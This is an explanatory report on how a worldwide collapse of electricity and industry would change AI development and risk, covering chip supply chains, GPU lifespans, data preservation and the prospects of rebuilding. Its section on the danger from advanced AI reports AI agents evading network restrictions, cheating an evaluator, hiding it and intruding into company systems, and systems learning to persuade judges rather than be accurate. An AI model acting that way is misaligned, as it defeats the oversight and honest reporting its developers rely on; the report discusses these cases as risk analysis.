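# How a global industrial collapse would change the course and risks of AI development

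## What is a global industrial collapse, and why does it bear on AI?

A global industrial collapse is a worldwide loss of electricity and industry that lasts so long that societies cannot simply restart them. Researchers have proposed that an extreme solar storm, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude, a coordinated cyberattack on power grids, a severe pandemic or nuclear war could cause one. No such collapse has ever happened. It would stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI), which depends on electricity, data centers and chip factories. Many researchers also think that advanced AI could destroy civilization or permanently cripple it. A collapse, though itself a catastrophe, would interrupt progress toward that possible AI catastrophe, and it is far from obvious how the risk from AI would change afterwards.

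Power cuts are common and normally end, but a blackout can become an industrial collapse if every system needed to restore power depends on another that is also down. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a case that begins with a pandemic. Illness, fear and quarantine keep staff away from the electricity companies, which then fail to repair ordinary storm damage, and small blackouts accumulate over some weeks. Eventually supply and demand on the grid become so unbalanced that power stations shut down automatically, and too few people come to work to restart them. Phones, the internet, water supply and the extraction of oil and gas then fail, and nobody can deliver the spare parts that the grid needs. Physical damage to the grid could have the same effect more quickly, because replacing a large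 custom-built transformer takes months, sometimes years.

The world stores only a few months' worth of food, and modern harvests depend on industrial fertilizer. Researchers have therefore generally assumed that a global loss of industry would cause mass starvation, although Denkenberger and colleagues think fairly cheap preparation could save nearly everyone.

An industrial collapse is a narrower event than a civilizational collapse. A reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, defines *civilizational collapse* as a drastic fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world for an extended time. An industrial collapse could lead to that if cities emptied and people cooperated only within their clans, but it need not. Extinction would be more extreme still. The forum essay *What is the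 likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* rates extinction as fairly unlikely even after a catastrophe that wrecked infrastructure, disturbed the climate for a while and killed 99.99% of people, leaving some 800,000 alive. Denkenberger and colleagues likewise consider it unlikely that a loss of industry would kill everyone directly. No past case exists to check these judgments against, but the whole question about AI depends on them, because people would have to survive to rebuild.

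### How far back?

The effect on AI depends heavily on how severe the collapse is. A convenient measure is the setback, the number of years of technological progress that a catastrophe undoes. Three levels of severity cover most of the range.

The mildest case, barely severe enough to count as a collapse, is a setback of about ten years. Industrial capacity drops to roughly its 2016 level, but governments, universities and companies still function, and most of the people who built today's AI are alive and remember how they did it.

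A setback of a century or more would return civilization to the technology of the 1920s or earlier. In the 1920s, richer places had electric light and radio, but no one had transistors or computers. Civilization would have to rebuild the electronics industry almost from nothing, and few people, if any, who had worked on AI would still be alive by the time it was rebuilt. Recovery could also take more or less time than the original development did. Survivors may redevelop a technology faster because they know it is possible, or more slowly if the easily mined fuel is gone.

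In the most severe case, industry is lost for many generations, people rely on hand tools and draft animals, and no one alive remembers industrial society. Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that a pre-industrial society usually takes around 500 years to become industrial, but stresses that his estimates are very rough. We don't know whether industry would return at all after a collapse this severe.

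Each cause can produce collapses of different severity. A single electromagnetic pulse might disable the grid over part of a continent, and many pulses in a world war might disable it everywhere. Whether a disaster set industry back ten years or many generations would depend on the physical damage and on whether people stayed fed and kept cooperating in the months afterward.

### The danger from advanced AI

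The strongest AI models of December 2026 work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, though people still steer much of it. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including AI research, has not clearly arrived, but it no longer seems far off.

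A global blackout in 2026 would interrupt work on advanced AI that is well under way and that a great many people understand, whereas one in 1990 would have delayed something nobody knew how to build. The AI transition is the period in which people first build advanced AI and either bring it safely under control or fail to. A civilization that had to rebuild after a collapse and then went through such a transition would be making a second attempt.

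Much of the worry about that transition concerns loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, the systems would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and be in an environment that allowed it.

Alignment concerns the tendency. It means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is difficult because a modern system learns its behavior from examples, and it can learn something other than what the developers had in mind. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, people's feedback on a system's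 answers made it better at convincing its human judges that the answers were right, but did not make the answers more accurate. The coin error was harmless, but the fear is that a far more capable system could go wrong in the same way and also hide the error or resist correction.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch problems in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control on that scale. Events soon afterward somewhat weakened the case for the more optimistic view. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts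 of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that no human directed the individual steps.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory. People stopped these agents, so control was not permanently lost. The episode is much better evidence that misaligned behavior arises in systems under development than of how a contest with a stronger system would end. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe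 loss of control.

Misuse, in which an AI helps a person do harm, is a separate danger that doesn't require the AI to be misaligned. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also possible causes of an industrial collapse, so AI could help cause the event that halts its own development. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might also deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop a rogue AI.

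Another risk is concentration of power. A government, company or small group that alone controlled the most capable AI might no longer need the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and might become impossible to remove. This could harm everyone else even if the AI were perfectly aligned with the people who give it orders.

The idea of an existential catastrophe makes these dangers comparable with an industrial collapse. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the standard definition of existential risks as those that threaten the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second half of the definition includes catastrophes that humanity survives. Bales (2025), in *AI & Society*, cites two examples from the philosopher Toby Ord: a permanent, dystopian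 dictatorship and a collapse of civilization from which nobody ever recovers.

### AI risk and total risk

As that last example shows, a collapse can reduce the risk from AI without making the future safer. A civilization that never regains industry will never build advanced AI, so it faces no risk from AI, but it has also lost nearly all of its potential.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake could be. Suppose that advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if there is no collapse. Suppose also that a collapse has a 20% chance of ending industry permanently, and that a civilization that recovers faces the same 10% risk from AI. Ignoring other dangers, a collapse would lower the risk from AI from 10% to 8% (80% of 10%). But the total risk of existential catastrophe, which includes the 20% chance that industry never recovers, would rise to 28%, nearly three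 times the original 10%.

A collapse could also lower the total risk. If today's world had a 50% chance of ruin from AI, and a rebuilt world only 10%, the same collapse would cut the total from 50% to 28%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the second attempt would be safer than the first. It also depends on when the collapse comes, since a world that had already managed the AI transition safely might have to risk it again, an added danger called Sisyphus risk. These percentages exclude deaths from starvation in the collapse itself, which may number in the billions.

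People often fail to distinguish between a collapse ending the danger from AI, postponing it, and changing the form in which it returns. A collapse would end the danger only if nobody ever built advanced AI again, either because recovery failed or because every later society able to build it chose not to. A delay has some value, since people alive in the meantime get to live out their lives, but it doesn't by itself reduce the risk. The danger could return in a better or worse form because the people who face it may be more cautious or more hostile to one another than those of 2026, and may know more or less about alignment.

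A short forum post, *Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, makes nearly the same division. It supposes that engineered diseases bring down civilization this decade without wiping out humanity, and that AI regresses for many decades. It then raises the question of whether the dark age would avert a greater catastrophe or only delay it by a century or so. It also raises the possibility that the survivors succeed at alignment but build a future on values so unlike ours that much of what we care about is lost. Denkenberger and colleagues also accept that a catastrophe could leave people with worse values, which advanced AI might then lock in, but argue that a loss of industry would delay such AI significantly, so the bad values might have faded by the time it arrived. This is reasonable, but it assumes that values damaged by a collapse would later improve, and a long dark age could as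 easily entrench them.

### A small literature

The forum post drew no comments, which is fairly typical for this subject. There is plenty of work on AI risk and a respectable amount on collapse, but very little connects the two, and most of what does consists of forum essays and passing remarks in a few papers. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, itself a forum essay, complains that writers on catastrophes short of extinction have hardly looked beyond the probability of eventual "recovery", a word with no standard definition. It proposes counting a civilization as recovered once its technology makes it again nearly able to cause its own collapse. For AI, it is more useful to define recovery as a return to a technological level at which people could build advanced AI.

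The main quantitative model, by Denkenberger and colleagues, compares the value of preparing for a loss of industry with the value of AI safety research. One version uses a poll taken after a presentation at a 2018 effective altruism conference in San Francisco. On average, the audience estimated that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16%. In a second version, which uses only Sandberg's inputs, the figure was 7%.

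The poll offered only broad ranges as answers. Half of the respondents chose the highest, from 10% to 100%, which the researchers entered in the model as 30%, so the 16% depends a good deal on the choice of 30%. The respondents were also interested in such risks and had just heard a talk about this one. A bigger problem for this report is that the question was about the long-term future as a whole. The 16% therefore reflects whatever the respondents believed about AI after a collapse, whether they thought of it as a danger escaped or as one still to come, and the effect of those beliefs can't be separated from the rest.

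## Which parts of AI would stop working, and which would survive?

In a global industrial collapse, most chatbots and agents would go offline within days, when data centers ran out of fuel for their backup generators. Chip production would halt at about the same time. But existing chips could keep working for years wherever someone could supply them with power, and some records of how AI works could outlast the chips by centuries.

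### Power and upkeep

Most AI computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs). A modern data center GPU draws 700 watts or more (Shilov, *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*), and nearly all of that power turns into heat. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs therefore needs at least 70 megawatts for the chips alone, plus a good deal more for cooling and the rest of the servers. If the cooling fails, the chips have to shut down within minutes. In a power cut, batteries typically power a data center for the first few minutes, and diesel generators for the next day or several days. After that it needs fuel deliveries, which an industrial collapse would also stop.

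Large transformers, which convert the high voltage of long-distance power lines into one that a building can use, would be among the slowest parts of the grid to replace. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the usual wait for a transformer has risen in four years from about six months to more than two years, and that only one US mill makes the special steel that large ones need. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey that put the average wait at 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the largest. These waits are for factories that have power, steel and staff, so the waits after a worldwide collapse would be at least as long.

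Survivors could still run a few servers without the whole grid, using a nearby hydroelectric dam, solar farm or diesel generator, but someone would have to maintain the servers. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. Many errors cleared only after staff reset a chip or rebooted a server, and one such recovery took 23 hours. The average server was available 99.5% of the time, but the researchers estimated that a large installation would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cover the failures.

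Software increasingly resolves hardware failures without human help. On the new cluster that *SIGMA* (2025) describes, the share of failures resolved this way rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. But such software often takes the faulty machine out of use and moves its work to a healthy one, and without new parts the healthy machines would eventually run out.

### New chips

An AI processor combines three main components, each from a very concentrated industry. The first is the logic chip, which does the calculations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chip fast enough to keep it running. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and Epoch AI describes all three as effectively sold out. The third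 is the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which all design AI chips, used more than 90% of the world's supply of both the memory and the packaging in 2025, so there is hardly any spare supply of either.

A factory normally makes the logic chip about 16 weeks before the finished processor ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Chips left unfinished when the power failed would probably be useless.

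The chip factories depend on an industry with even fewer companies. The factories print their finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine takes 18 months to build and costs more than $150 million, according to MacroPolo. ASML in turn depends on suppliers it could not easily replace, such as the German firms Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. A factory also needs specialists to keep its machines calibrated, and some of these specialists work for a manufacturer on another continent.

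Chip factories also use extremely pure chemicals and gases, including helium. On February 28, 2026, Iranian strikes hit Ras Laffan in Qatar. According to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, this shut one of the world's two plants making helium pure enough for chips and removed about 30% of the global helium supply. The article warned that the loss would affect chip factories within weeks. Morningstar's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* explained that the factories kept running because they had stocks on site, gas in storage caverns and suppliers in several countries.

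The industry can evidently survive losing a large supplier, but it did so partly by buying from places that still had power. In a global collapse, few or no such places would remain, and stocks of helium are of little use to a factory without electricity. It is much harder to estimate how long survivors might take to rebuild such factories.

### Why training would stop first

Developers train a model by having many chips, usually GPUs, process examples and repeatedly adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. In the usual method, every chip must finish its share of a step before any can start the next, so one failed GPU can stop thousands of others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the technology company Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, roughly once every three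 hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimated that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. The engineers raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that only the group with the failed chip had to restart while the others continued. Some faults still took people hours or days to find. In one case, the engineers traced corrupted results to 32 numbers out of 2 trillion, and then to a single faulty server.

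Software can keep a training run going through failures, but it can't supply the electricity. Training also causes swings in power demand that are too large for a dam supplying one town to absorb. During the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs could start or pause together, instantly raising or lowering the power draw by tens of megawatts.

Smaller training runs might still be possible. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a team that trained a model with 65 billion weights on 480 GPUs. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use because hardware failed almost every week. A community with a few hundred working GPUs, a reliable power station and the right people could in principle do something similar. The result would be far behind the most capable models of the day, and few communities would think it worth the power.

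Running a finished model takes far less hardware and power than training one. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster that was built entirely from second-hand parts and ran for a year. Its GPUs were Nvidia V100s from around 2018, which data centers had retired and now sell for about $60 each. Sixteen of them could run a Llama model with 70 billion weights at about 190 tokens (word fragments) a second, and four could run one with 8 billion weights at nearly 7,000. At roughly 300 watts a chip, the sixteen need about 5 kilowatts, which a small diesel generator can supply.

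Old chips waste electricity, though. On the larger model, the V100s emitted about 41 times as much carbon per token as current hardware, mainly because they drew much more power. Survivors with little electricity would do better to salvage the newest GPUs they could find.

### How long would the chips last?

Nobody has run a large fleet of AI chips for decades without spare parts, so any estimate of how long one would last is an extrapolation. One starting point is Shilov's published estimate that about 9% of data center GPUs fail each year. It is based on the Llama 3 training run, in which faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72 over 54 days. Those 220 interruptions correspond to about 1,490 a year, or 9% of the number of GPUs in the 16,384-GPU cluster.

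If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, about 62% would still work after 5 years, 39% after 10 and 15% after 20.

The true rate of permanent loss could well be lower, because a failure that interrupts training often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware fixed 23% of failures, and another on 256 GPUs, where it fixed 73%. Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents in their year of operation and fixed 50 of them with a reset. The other eight required a new part, a rate of 6.25% per GPU per year, and only one of the eight broken parts was a GPU. However, they had stress-tested the chips beforehand and thrown out the weak ones.

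The longest good record of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) puts their combined service at more than 100,000 GPU-years, so the failure rate was roughly 4% a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a much higher rate from an IBM report, which found hardware failures at 2% to 5% a month, many of them needing repair by the manufacturer. The table shows what each rate would imply if every failure were permanent.

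| Assumed loss rate | Basis | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | Titan | 82% | 66% | 44% |
| 6.25% a year | Cao and colleagues | 72% | 52% | 28% |
| 9% a year | Shilov | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 2% a month | IBM, low end | 30% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5% a month | IBM, high end | 5% | 0.2% | almost none |

The 20-year column is the least reliable. It assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, but capacitors dry out and solder joints crack with age. Titan's operators also had to rework the machine three times, including once on the GPU circuit boards, and survivors might be unable to do the same. But Titan's GPUs lasted much longer where the cooling was better. Survivors could run a few chips gently and keep the rest as spares, switched off and stored somewhere dry.

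Heavily used GPUs probably last longer than three years, though Shilov also quotes an unnamed Alphabet architect who says three years is the maximum. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced this claim to an anonymous investor's post that apparently quotes a paid interview, and he thinks it is wrong. He cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI processors running at full load. He also notes that over 95% of the GPUs at the bottom of Titan's cabinets, where the cold air came in, survived three years. Companies do often replace GPUs after about three years, but usually because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

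The number of working chips probably wouldn't be the tightest limit for the first decade or two. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia alone shipped more than 3 million data center GPUs in 2023. If 15% still worked after 20 years, that would be 450,000, or 27 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3. But they would be scattered across the world in buildings without power, and each would need a working server, compatible software and someone who knew how to set it up.

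### Files, film and paper

The knowledge behind AI exists mostly as digital files, which the philosopher William MacAskill argues would decay quickly in a long collapse. Flash drives and the solid-state drives in laptops store data as electric charges, which leak away when the drive has no power. Hard drives store data magnetically, which lasts longer, but their moving parts can seize. Even an intact file can't be read without a computer, an operating system and the right software.

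| Medium | Likely life without upkeep | What it takes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | Centuries, if dry | Knowledge of the language |
| Microfilm | Centuries | A lens and a light |
| Flash or solid-state drive | Perhaps only a few years | A working, compatible computer |
| Hard drive | Decades, often less for the moving parts | A working computer, possibly clean-room repairs |
| Archival film with digital data | 500 to 1,000 years by design | A scanner and a computer to decode the images |
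| Quartz glass (experimental) | Thousands of years, by developers' estimates | A polarizing microscope and decoding software |

The best-known attempt to archive software durably is the GitHub Arctic Code Vault. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, copied its active public projects onto archival film and stored the reels in a former coal mine in Arctic Svalbard. Most of the film holds code as patterns of dots that only a computer can decode, but it also includes guides that people can read. The main snapshot dates from February 2020, so it contains no current AI models.

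Paper is much better for preserving the ideas behind AI than the models themselves. A short book could explain the main methods of modern AI. But a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 4 gigabytes. Printed as letters and digits at 1,500 bytes per page, it would fill about 2.7 million pages, or more than 5,000 thick books, and someone would have to scan every page without errors to use the model again.

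One reader of MacAskill's argument replied that the lifespan of a single drive matters little because files are so easy to copy. A file can last indefinitely if people copy it to a new device every few years. Popular open-weight models, which anyone can download, are already stored on many private computers.

Having many copies protects data very well against fire, theft and flood, which strike one place at a time, but much less well against leaking charge, which affects every unpowered flash drive at once. Copying also requires working computers and storage media. People would have both after a ten-year setback, so the reply is clearly right in that case. If industry disappeared for many generations, the last drive would fail long before anyone could build another, and MacAskill's pessimism seems justified.

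A century-long setback is an intermediate case. Survivors might preserve files on salvaged equipment for two or three decades, but they would then need either a factory that could make new drives or a durable medium such as film. A stock of unused hard drives would lengthen that period, and so would printing the most important documents early, while printers still worked.

### AI as a tool for rebuilding

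During those first decades, AI could help people recover. An ordinary laptop can run a small model offline on perhaps 50 watts, which one solar panel can supply in sunshine. Such a model could explain how to chlorinate water, translate a pump manual or suggest why a generator won't start. It would also make mistakes, which would be harder to catch without the internet or a library. For medicine or electrical work, a printed manual would be safer where one existed, and it would be sensible to keep a downloaded encyclopedia alongside the model.

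Large models would be more capable and could still run on surviving hardware. A model with a trillion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up about 500 gigabytes. According to Cao and colleagues, each of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has 192 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them could hold three copies of the model. The server would draw about 10 kilowatts, which a small hydroelectric plant could supply.

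Getting a model's weights may be harder than powering a server to run them. The companies with the strongest models usually keep the weights on their own guarded machines. In a collapse, their staff would have to reach those machines, unlock the files and copy them before the power ran out, while worrying mostly about food. Open-weight models would be more likely to survive because people outside these companies already have copies.

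Another reader of MacAskill's argument thinks survivors would try hard to keep powerful models running, and would very probably succeed. He imagines a collapse after people have built superintelligent AI, which far exceeds human ability. For the first couple of decades, people could run it on existing hardware and ask for its advice. It would advise them to move its weights from solid-state drives to hard drives, then to something longer-lasting, and would work out the minimum industry needed to keep a few machines running.

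The timing is plausible because, by the decay figures, quite a few GPUs should last 20 years. But even good advice from an AI wouldn't replace missing factories. A superintelligent AI might find a much simpler way to make usable chips, but there may not be one. The argument is weaker still for a collapse in 2026, because today's models can't reliably plan an industrial recovery, though they could make a small group of engineers considerably more productive.

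### Regional collapses and robots

If industry collapsed in East Asia but not in North America or Europe, North American and European data centers would keep running, with their staff, files and weights intact. But most of the supply of advanced chips would disappear, since TSMC makes most of its chips in Taiwan and two of the three main memory makers are South Korean. AI companies would have to work mainly with the chips they already owned. Training runs would stop growing for years, though researchers could still improve the software.

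If North America and Europe collapsed and East Asia did not, many of the largest data centers would lose power, but East Asia's chip factories would keep running at first. They would soon run short of foreign supplies. ASML could no longer send new machines or parts, and helium would be harder to get because only a handful of countries produce it and the United States is the largest producer (Fortune, 2026).

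Shortages would also spread to grid equipment. The Johns Hopkins University study that Tuddenham describes projects that the United States could be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high. If a trade disruption cut materials from unstable trading partners by up to 70%, the shortage would grow to about 25%. That would be serious, but a country could manage it. A surviving industrial region could also send equipment and engineers to the rest of the world, so a regional collapse would more likely delay advanced AI by years than by generations.

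Capable robots could also make a collapse less likely or shorter. A third reader of MacAskill's argument notes that a pandemic can't infect AI systems or robots, that they need energy and minerals but no farms, and that a few systems could hold the expertise of nearly every trade. Denkenberger and colleagues describe a pandemic that causes a blackout because repair crews stay home. Robots that could mend power lines and restart power stations would prevent that blackout.

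No robot in 2026 could do all that unaided. Robots would also help less in a collapse that began with damaged equipment, because they too would need charging, spare parts and computer chips. They would provide strong protection only once they could run the mines and factories needed to make more robots. A civilization with that ability would probably already have built advanced AI, so robots offer much less protection against a collapse that happens before advanced AI is built.

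## Would advanced AI be built again, and how long would that take?

If most governments, universities and engineers survived a collapse, people would almost certainly build advanced AI again, perhaps within five to fifteen years. A collapse that ended industry for many generations would probably delay it by centuries, and might prevent it altogether. Nobody has data on events this severe, so the estimates for the longer delays are mostly guesses.

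### The case for a delay

MacAskill is the most confident that technology would return. He puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left about 8 million alive. Today's technology is close to what advanced AI requires, so his figure is also a rough estimate of the chance that humanity could attempt to build AI again.

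The figure is MacAskill's personal judgment, based partly on work by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. He takes her work to suggest that many practical skills, such as small-scale farming and improvising electric power, would survive reasonably well because so many people have them. He thinks knowledge held by only a tiny community of experts would survive poorly, and much of chip-making is knowledge of that kind. His confidence therefore has to depend on later generations working out that knowledge again with whatever books they have, rather than on chip engineers surviving. The figure has no deadline, so a return after 5,000 years would still count.

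Later generations would have strong reasons to try to build advanced AI again. A region that rebuilt its power stations and machine tools could outproduce and outfight its neighbors, who would have to catch up or submit. Later generations would also know that AI is possible, which the first AI researchers did not. Those researchers spent decades on approaches that failed, but anyone who had read a history of the 2020s would know that large neural networks trained on a great deal of text can write software and prove theorems.

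Redeveloping AI also becomes more likely with time. If a society without industry had only a 10% chance per century of redeveloping AI, it would have a 65% chance of succeeding within 1,000 years and a 99.5% chance within 5,000 years. Natural disasters would be unlikely to end humanity first. Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.01% per century, or about 0.5% over 5,000 years.

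This calculation assumes that the chance stays at 10% every century. If something essential is permanently lost, the chance is near zero in every century, and more time doesn't help. So anyone who thinks a collapse would end AI permanently has to identify an obstacle that lasts.

### Could the world forget how to make chips?

One candidate is the loss of tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing a nuclear weapon depends on such knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, their know-how would be lost when they died, and the world would have uninvented the bomb in an important but limited sense.

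The history of the first atomic bombs supports this argument. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of it, the physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 18 physicists and 20 assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of the growth came from practical problems that nobody had taken seriously, such as how to cast high explosive without cracks or bubbles. In 18 months the laboratory received more than 20,000 explosive castings for its tests and rejected many others.

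Detailed instructions did surprisingly little to speed up the second country to build an atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a full description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, and Stalin gave the work top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi tell the story in a newspaper essay, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Much of the effort went into making plutonium in a country wrecked by war, but the designers also had to develop the practical skills afresh. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

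The ability to make advanced chips would be much easier to lose than the ability to make nuclear weapons. When MacKenzie and Spinardi did their interviews, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers. Chip-making depends on thousands of firms, many of which have their own small groups of specialists.

That knowledge could be lost quickly as the death toll rises. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that advanced chips require 1,000 separate specialties, that 50 people in the world have mastered each one, and that deaths strike at random. If 90% of people died, about 5 of the 1,000 specialties would have no surviving expert. If 99% died, about 600 would have none, and if 99.9% died, about 950. In reality, the experts live close together in places like Taiwan, so a single regional disaster could eliminate a whole specialty.

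If the setback lasted a century, nearly all the surviving chip engineers would die before anyone could reopen a factory. They could teach apprentices, but chipmaking is hard to teach without the machines.

American nuclear testing shows how fast a technique can decay when nobody practices it. The United States carried out its last explosive test in 1992, and from 1993 the government required its weapons laboratories to stay ready to resume within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. These efforts achieved little, according to *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023). A Johns Hopkins University report concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet the deadline because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. A retired associate director of Los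 Alamos thought the laboratories would essentially have to reinvent the whole process.

All this happened in less than thirty years, in a rich country with intact records and a program meant to prevent it. But the case is evidence of decay, not of permanent loss. Nobody had urgently needed a test, and Ritchie accepts that a state determined to rebuild nuclear weapons, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed.

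MacKenzie also warns against overstating the idea of uninvention. People who know that a bomb is feasible are more willing to try, and they waste less effort. The Soviet project, for example, could safely concentrate on plutonium because the Americans had already shown that plutonium worked. Some of the necessary skills would survive in other industries, such as nuclear power. A group that wanted only a crude bomb might be able to skip much of what earlier programs did.

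Most of this applies to chips as well. Rebuilders would know that silicon works, so they wouldn't need to spend years on rival materials. They would also want precision optics and pure chemicals for other purposes. The point about crude bombs applies less well, because a crude chip is of little use for advanced AI. They could make up for slow chips by using more of them, but only until electricity ran short.

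The loss of tacit knowledge therefore looks like a reason to expect a long delay. Engineers first acquired all of this knowledge without teachers, so their successors could presumably do so again. If written descriptions helped them as little as they helped the Soviet bomb designers, chips like those of 2026 would take about as long to develop as they did originally, nearly 80 years from the first transistor in 1947. This assumes the descriptions survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect the physics in textbooks to last "short of social catastrophe", but a severe industrial collapse would be such a catastrophe.

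### Obstacles that might last longer

A world with too few people couldn't support an industry this specialized. Jehn notes that 50% to 80% of people in pre-industrial societies typically worked in farming. If the same share of MacAskill's 8 million survivors farmed, that would leave 1.6 to 4 million people, including children, for everything else, and they would be scattered across the planet.

The population would grow, but possibly very slowly. Japan's population rose from 4.5 million in 725 to 33.7 million in 1872, or about 0.18% a year, according to Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). At that rate, 8 million people would need about 2,750 years to become a billion, roughly the world's population in 1800. But growth was uneven. It averaged nearly 0.8% a year from 1600 to 1721, fast enough to turn 8 million into a billion in about 620 years, then almost stopped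 for the next century and a half.

Rebuilding industry may not require a billion people. Britain began to industrialize with around ten million, although it could trade with much of the rest of the world. A small population would probably delay chips for much longer than steam engines, but there is no obvious reason it would prevent them forever.

A ban on AI could in principle last forever, but only if every society able to build advanced AI kept to it for as long as it had that ability. MacAskill describes a more gradual scenario, in which humanity gets through a first AI transition with some bad scares and then bans advanced AI completely. Meanwhile birth rates keep falling, and over the centuries key industries shut down. By 2400 the world has a few hundred million people, in societies that can no longer make advanced chips. Even then, he expects the population to recover eventually and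 to face AI again. One of his readers doubted that the decline would get that far, because groups with high birth rates would tend to replace shrinking ones.

Fuel could also be an obstacle, because the first industrial revolution used up much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach.

The most basic disagreement is over whether industrial society was ever likely to arise. In 2015, Nick Beckstead spoke to historians on both sides for GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*. Economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that had developed in Europe. People in that culture experimented, questioned authority, looked for general laws of nature and wanted to put their discoveries to use. Mokyr thinks that without it, no country would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

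David Christian, who studies history on the largest scales, disagreed. He thinks that once a species can pass large amounts of knowledge from one generation to the next, it is almost bound to eventually use fossil fuels. His evidence is that four parts of the world (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) had little contact with one another but, in his view, developed along similar lines at different speeds. He also told Beckstead that most historians are suspicious of claims like this.

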